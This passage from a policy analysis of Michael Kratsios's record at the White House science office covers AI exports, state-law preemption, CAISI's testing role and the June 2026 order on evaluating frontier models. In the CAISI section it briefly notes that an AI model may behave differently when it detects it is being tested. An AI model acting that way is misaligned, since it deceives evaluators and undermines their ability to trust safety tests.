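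Under questioning from Whitesides, Kratsios said that nobody at OSTP took part in decisions on individual grants. That denial could be true even if OSTP decided which programmes the NSF should fund and how much money they should have. But the chart does not prove interference, since a White House science office has ordinary reasons to talk to a science agency. Congress had appropriated the money to the NSF, so a record of who moved it and under what authority would settle the matter.

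The Democrats asked for a briefing by 14 August but acknowledged that, as the minority, they could not compel him to testify. They will be able to from January 2027, when they take control of the House. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

### Selling the American AI stack

Abroad, the plan mainly aims to get other countries to use American AI. It defines the "full AI technology stack" as hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Groups of companies propose packages that combine these layers, and the Commerce Department selects among the proposals. Other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation, then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements.

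Kratsios traces the idea to his first term, when he tried to persuade other governments to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. He told CSIS that many refused, even though better Western equipment was available, because the United States could not offer a convenient package with financing. He thinks AI matters more than telecoms did, because governments will feed tax, health and other records into the models they use to serve the public. He also thinks the American position is stronger this time, because American companies make the best chips and models.

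His interviewer, Gregory Allen, objected that foreign buyers were already eager to buy American AI. Kratsios answered that a technology minister in a poorer country, unlike a large American company, may not have the staff to compare cloud providers, models and applications, or the money to pay for them. This is a reasonable argument for helping poorer countries, but a much weaker one for helping rich allies, which can buy what they want without a government programme.

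The programme has moved slowly. In January 2026, almost six months after Trump's order, Kratsios was still promising a request for proposals and a formal launch "in the coming months". In New Delhi in February, he announced new AI financing from several American agencies and a World Bank fund, a scheme to include foreign companies in the packages, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers within the Peace Corps, all to support the programme (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He did not name a country that had bought a full package.

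Other agreements outside the programme have gone further. In the autumn of 2025, Britain, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with the United States that set out areas for cooperation but do not oblige anyone to buy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These were hardware sales under export licences, and the buyers were among the customers who least needed help with financing.

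In New Delhi, Kratsios presented the stack as a route to "real AI sovereignty". American companies would build the infrastructure, the customer would own it, and sensitive data could stay within the country. He argued that no country can make every part of the stack itself, which is true of the United States too. But a buyer could reasonably doubt that this arrangement amounts to sovereignty, because a country that owns its data centre may still depend on American companies for replacement chips and new models, and on Washington for permission to import them. The AI Action Plan also recommends pressing allies to copy American export controls, possibly using tariffs, and exploring chip features that reveal their location.

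Kratsios wants to sell widely while keeping the most advanced chips from China. When Allen asked about Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that Trump had decided to let China buy, Kratsios replied that each sale would still need a licence. He was less worried about smuggling than about Chinese companies renting computers abroad to train large models. He argued that data centre operators could catch this by checking who their customers were and watching for very large training runs.

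### The April 2026 memorandum on China

Chip controls do not stop a rival from copying a model through its public service. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading developers forbid competitors from using their models this way.

Kratsios had hinted at the problem in New Delhi, where he said American companies recognised "tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rivals' claimed breakthroughs. In April 2026 he made the accusation directly, in a memorandum to federal agencies about large-scale Chinese efforts to distil American models. China rejected the charge.

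The memorandum fits the plan's instruction that agencies help AI companies protect their technology, and the government can usefully pass on intelligence that no single company has. But any sanctions would have to come from other departments, and it is hard to tell how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own research. The accusation also complicates the export programme, because the more widely American companies offer their models, the more accounts they have to watch.

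### The case against global governance

At a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. He repeated this in New Delhi and explained his reasons more fully.

He argued that AI governance "must be local", because people in different countries have different needs. He warned that international bodies use safety, climate and equity as excuses for central management, which could make AI a tool of "tyrannical control". He thought rules based on speculative risks protect established companies from competitors and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades.

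António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took the opposite view at the same summit, saying that a handful of countries should not decide the future of AI. An international forum may be the only place where a country with no leading AI company has a say over the systems its citizens use. Kratsios's offer gives such a country a choice of products but no say in how their makers test them.

Local rules also cannot deal with every danger. The AI Action Plan acknowledges that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, either of which could harm countries far from where the model was built. The plan recommends working with allies to ensure "international adoption" of biosecurity screening. It also tells the State and Commerce departments to promote international approaches to AI governance that favour innovation. "Totally reject" therefore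 overstates the position of the administration, which accepts some international governance if it can shape the terms.

Kratsios's opposition to binding international rules has hardly changed since 2018. His support for the OECD AI Principles in 2019 is consistent with that position, because the principles are voluntary.

His attitude to voluntary cooperation has changed more. In 2019 he praised the OECD's text, but in New Delhi he dismissed "purely symbolic" international efforts and criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, for its "atmosphere of fear". The AI Action Plan lists the OECD among the bodies that have proposed AI frameworks, and says too many such efforts are burdensome, vague or open to Chinese influence.

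One possible explanation is who belongs to each organization. Kratsios valued the OECD as a group of like-minded democracies, and the plan still supports cooperation among like-minded countries, whereas China has a vote at the UN. But in his January 2026 statement to Congress, he listed the G7 among the forums where the administration was pushing back. All G7 members are democracies that endorsed the OECD AI Principles in 2019.

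## His views on risk-based regulation and AI safety

Kratsios wants the agencies that already oversee each field to regulate particular uses of AI, rather than have governments regulate AI itself. The fullest early statement of this approach is the Office of Management and Budget's 2020 guidance to regulators, which Executive Order 13859 called for.

### The 2020 guidance to regulators

The guidance covered AI outside the federal government and set ten principles for agencies that were considering new rules.

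| Principle | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote AI that is reliable enough for people to accept |
| Public participation | Let the public comment on proposed rules |
| Scientific integrity and information quality | Rely on sound evidence that others can check |
| Risk assessment and management | Decide which risks are acceptable and concentrate on the rest |
| Benefits and costs | Compare an AI system with whatever it would replace |
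| Flexibility | Prefer performance goals to rigid technical requirements |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Consider whether AI adds to unlawful discrimination or reduces it |
| Disclosure and transparency | Consider whether people should know when they are dealing with AI |
| Safety and security | Encourage protection against failures and attacks |
| Interagency coordination | Keep policies consistent across agencies |

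An agency first had to ask whether existing law already dealt with the problem. If not, it had to consider options such as pilot projects and voluntary standards before writing a rule. It had to prevent only those foreseeable risks that could cause unacceptable harm or whose expected costs exceeded the expected benefits. It would judge those risks against existing practice, for instance by comparing driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

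The guidance applied only to "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks. It left out systems that could match or surpass people across many fields, because the budget office considered them theoretical. By 2026 the models that most worried the White House were general-purpose ones.

Kratsios presented the draft guidance as an alternative to European regulation and urged allies to avoid "innovation-killing" models. When the European Commission proposed special requirements for high-risk AI in February 2020, he objected that the proposal sorted AI into just two groups, although risk varies along a spectrum. Nevertheless, both approaches tied the strictness of rules to the risk of a use. They differed mainly in that the Commission wanted binding requirements across many sectors, while the American guidance let each agency decide whether to have any.

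### The argument for sector-specific regulation

Kratsios made the same case to a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025, saying that AI rules should be "use case and sector specific, not broad and sweeping" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). His two usual examples are that the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI that diagnoses disease and the Federal Aviation Administration should regulate drones.

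Kratsios starts from the claim that the harm AI does depends on how people use it. This is often true, since a fact invented by a chatbot is a nuisance in a school essay but could kill someone if it ends up in a prescription. Still, a developer can sometimes prevent a harm more easily than the government can pursue every user who causes it.

That problem came up at a House hearing on 14 January 2026, shortly after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Kratsios said that misuse required accountability, "not necessarily blanket restrictions" on the technology, and that agencies should remove employees who misused Grok. Lofgren replied that the government would still be paying Musk for a tool with no barrier against such images.

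Kratsios also argues that existing regulators know their fields and can update their rules as technology changes. The FDA has medical reviewers and decades of experience with devices, which a new AI agency would lack. Other regulators are less prepared, and few published the AI plans that the 2020 guidance required. Some problems also cross every sector. Senator John Hickenlooper gave the example of labelling AI-generated content, and Kratsios agreed that research on detecting it deserved funding. He already supports some rules that apply across sectors, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, whether people or AI made them.

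He also claims that broad rules, written early, slow innovation and favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Compliance does have fixed costs, which are harder on start-ups. But legislators can exempt small companies. California's law on frontier models reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so repealing those duties would do little for smaller start-ups.

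Kratsios's main example of a broad rule is the European Union's AI Act, which he calls "one-size-fits-all". This is a poor description of a law that bans a few uses, puts strict requirements on others and leaves most alone, although it adds separate duties for general-purpose models. He also blames the act for Europe's weakness in AI. The act did not create the gap with the United States, though it might have widened it, because Europe was behind well before the first obligations took effect in 2025.

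Finally, he argues that differing state laws force companies to comply with up to 50 sets of rules. This is his strongest point about cost, because online products cross state lines easily. It supports a single national standard but does not show how strict that standard should be. It is also in some tension with his argument abroad that AI governance "must be local". He could answer that the states, unlike countries, share one market and one federal government.

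Kratsios's support for sector-by-sector regulation can conflict with his support for preempting state AI laws. If federal regulators cover only their own sectors, some uses of AI will have no federal rule, and states may be the only governments regulating them. Preemption would then remove the state rules without replacing them.

### A diagnostic tool and a model that finds software flaws

The system Kratsios favours works well for devices like the eye-disease detector that the FDA approved in 2018. Its maker had to show that it could do a specific job, detecting diabetic eye disease in adults. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients in which the device correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Reviewers could weigh the missed cases against the benefit of screening people who might otherwise never see an eye specialist. They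 could also restrict the approval to the purpose and patients the maker had studied.

Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose model that the company gave to selected organisations in April 2026, does not fit this procedure. It is very good at finding security flaws in software, which can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. The FDA can set security requirements for medical devices, and banking regulators can inspect banks, but neither decides whether a developer may release the model. Prosecutors can charge an attacker, but usually only after the damage has been done.

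In May 2026, at the conference of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, an interviewer asked Kratsios which agency would oversee a chatbot or other generative tool. In the institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, he answers that the FDA would regulate a language model applied to health, and that existing criminal law covers crimes committed with a chatbot. These answers do not cover who should examine a general model before its release, which he addressed separately as a matter of the government's capacity to test models.

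### Waivers from federal rules

Kratsios believes that old rules can obstruct new uses of AI. This view led OSTP to ask in September 2025 for examples of federal rules that hinder AI, including rules that assume a person is operating the machine. Kratsios promised the Senate subcommittee a summary of the findings.

He also backed the aims of the SANDBOX Act, a bill from the Republican senator Ted Cruz. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. Cruz told the September hearing that an AI developer or user could ask the government to waive or modify a federal rule. The government could grant the request for two years if the participant took responsibility, in a written agreement, for reducing risks to health and consumers. Laws against fraud and other offences would still apply.

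Kratsios supported sandboxes with an example from Trump's first term, when a pilot programme let companies fly drones in ways that the usual rules prohibited. He said data from the programme had helped the aviation regulator write a new rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. The example is good evidence for sandboxes where officials can confine a test to certain places and stop it, but weaker evidence for sandboxes that test software able to reach millions of people at once.

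The bill would put the sandbox programme inside OSTP, giving the office a regulatory role it has never had. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, doubted that the programme belonged there. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether Kratsios would grant or refuse waivers himself, he said the power "sits with the agencies".

### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress had already considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump tried to stop state regulation through an executive order, which *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI".

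The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. It required the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws in consultation with Kratsios, and required Kratsios and Sacks to draft legislation for a national framework. The administration still needed a court or Congress to override a state law. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

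At the January hearing, Democrats asked Kratsios how much power the order gave him. Don Beyer asked which part of the Constitution allowed an OSTP director to overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that the decision belonged to the commerce secretary, who would consult him, and that the criteria were still "to be determined". Valerie Foushee asked what the order meant by laws that make AI alter "truthful outputs", and how the administration would determine the truth. He referred her to a budget office memorandum on federal purchasing of AI, which does not address which state laws are acceptable.

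Kratsios was more specific about what a federal law should leave alone, naming state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure, and on the state's own use of AI. The IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy specialists, reported these as exemptions from the order, but in his testimony Kratsios presented them as limits on the legislation he was to propose. Those limits would not necessarily protect a state from a lawsuit or a loss of funds.

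Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, supported preemption but wanted Congress to define the federal role first and leave the rest to the states. Beyer also accepted that a meaningful national law could replace conflicting state ones, but he objected to restraining the states before Congress had acted. He said a bipartisan task force had offered about 80 legislative proposals and only the Take It Down Act had passed.

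### The legislative recommendations and their fate

The administration sent its proposal to Congress in the spring of 2026. Kratsios described three of its elements at the Milken conference. Technology companies would have to give parents tools to control what their children see and how AI interacts with them. The government would build up its ability to evaluate the risks of AI models. A single national framework would replace separate state laws. He hoped Congress would pass the proposal that year, but acknowledged that this would be difficult.

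Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published their own draft on 4 June. It would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and preempted certain state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The time limit was a plausible compromise, since it would give companies temporary relief and Congress a reason to return to the subject. But a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

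Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress had still not enacted a national framework by early December, and the Democratic victory in the midterms makes the framework Kratsios wants harder to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) noted that members of the new Congress want stricter rules but would need to get them past Trump's veto, and saw room for a light-touch compromise. Deadlock is at least as likely, and it would leave the state laws in force unless courts struck them down.

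### CAISI and the meaning of safety

Kratsios treats AI safety partly as a problem of measurement. At the January hearing he called CAISI's renaming an important step towards a body "focused on standards and innovation". He wanted it to develop reliable ways of measuring things, a strength of its parent agency, NIST. In September he had told senators that people were too quick to ask what to test for, when researchers did not yet know how to test AI models properly. Once NIST had worked out the methods, any agency or company could use them.

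This is a serious point because a poor test can create false confidence. A model may score well because it has seen the questions before, or behave differently when it detects a test. But the government cannot always wait for better testing methods, because developers release new models every few months.

He also criticized the government's choice of models to test, telling the House subcommittee that there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a few frontier models. He said most businesses would use smaller models adapted to a particular task with their own data, so a bank or hospital needed a standard way to check the model it was actually using. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it does not address a dangerous ability that appears first in a frontier model. The AI Action Plan, which he helped write, had given CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models.

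Kratsios also has a political objection to the old institute. He accused the Biden administration of trying to limit the market to a handful of developers that it could control through NIST's standards. However, the institute had no power to license developers, and its testing agreements with them were voluntary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI still has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The change of name altered the body's stated purpose more than it altered this testing.

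Obernolte asked whether Congress should make CAISI permanent by law, so that each new president would not start again with a new body. Kratsios praised CAISI's work on standards but, according to IAPP, did not endorse the idea. CAISI's instability became more obvious in July 2026, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation.

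In January, George Whitesides told Kratsios that it was probably irresponsible not to have a plan for systems that might improve themselves until they surpassed people. Kratsios wanted the government to fund researchers working on the problem, but said that trying to "regulate hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. Beyer later objected that what was still theoretical could soon become real.

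Waiting for evidence before regulating is reasonable when a harm is small enough to correct afterwards, but riskier when the first clear evidence could be a disaster. Kratsios's distinction between research and regulation allows some precaution, but he did not say what evidence would justify a rule.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Kratsios said at the Milken conference in May that Mythos had found weaknesses in government systems, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had strong cyber abilities. He described this as an opportunity to repair the flaws before adversaries could exploit them. The national cyber director, not Kratsios, was running the response.

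He also said the government needed to be able to test models for many kinds of danger. Mythos was good at cyber operations, but a later model might be good at tasks related to biological or nuclear threats. In the same interview, he repeated that regulation should be specific to each use and sector.

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead, PBS News reported. Trump had reportedly heard objections from Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). He signed a revised text on 2 June. Mitchell calls the earlier version broader, but the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only two notable differences: the commerce secretary was added to the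 officials to be consulted, and the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a process with several steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting Kratsios and others.
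3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, which may come before public release. Companies can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. It also directs agencies to improve their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws with industry.

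*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House denied it was conducting oversight of AI models. Both descriptions have some basis, since the government has a formal process for examining the most capable models before release but no power under the order to delay one.

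CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September. Keeping the tests secret is understandable because the details could help attackers, but it is harder to justify withholding the general terms, which outsiders need to judge what companies have agreed to do.

### Whether his view changed

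Kratsios put more weight on testing frontier models in May 2026 than he had before. In September 2025, when a senator asked about biosecurity, he mentioned the government's ability to test language models but said that, "more importantly", AI's potential for biological breakthroughs was a huge opportunity. In January 2026 he complained that frontier models got too much attention. In May he wanted the government to be ready to test them for dangers that had not yet appeared.

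He could say that Mythos had supplied the evidence he had asked for in January, since the model had found real flaws. That explains his support for cyber testing, but not his wish to prepare for biological and nuclear risks in future models, a kind of precaution he had previously confined mostly to research. He was also describing the administration's proposal to Congress, so his words may reflect a change in White House policy as much as a change in his own views.

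Nothing he said in May departs from his earlier position on compulsory rules. He asked for the capacity to evaluate models and "respond accordingly", but did not call for the power to block them. His remarks after the order add little. On 10 June, IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026) reported that he called AI a "magical technology" that ordinary Americans, especially the young, needed to understand.

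The order is also narrower than the capacity he described at the Milken conference. Its classified tests cover cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI might still test it under a voluntary agreement. If CAISI found a serious danger and the developer still wanted to release the model, the order would give the government no way to stop the release.
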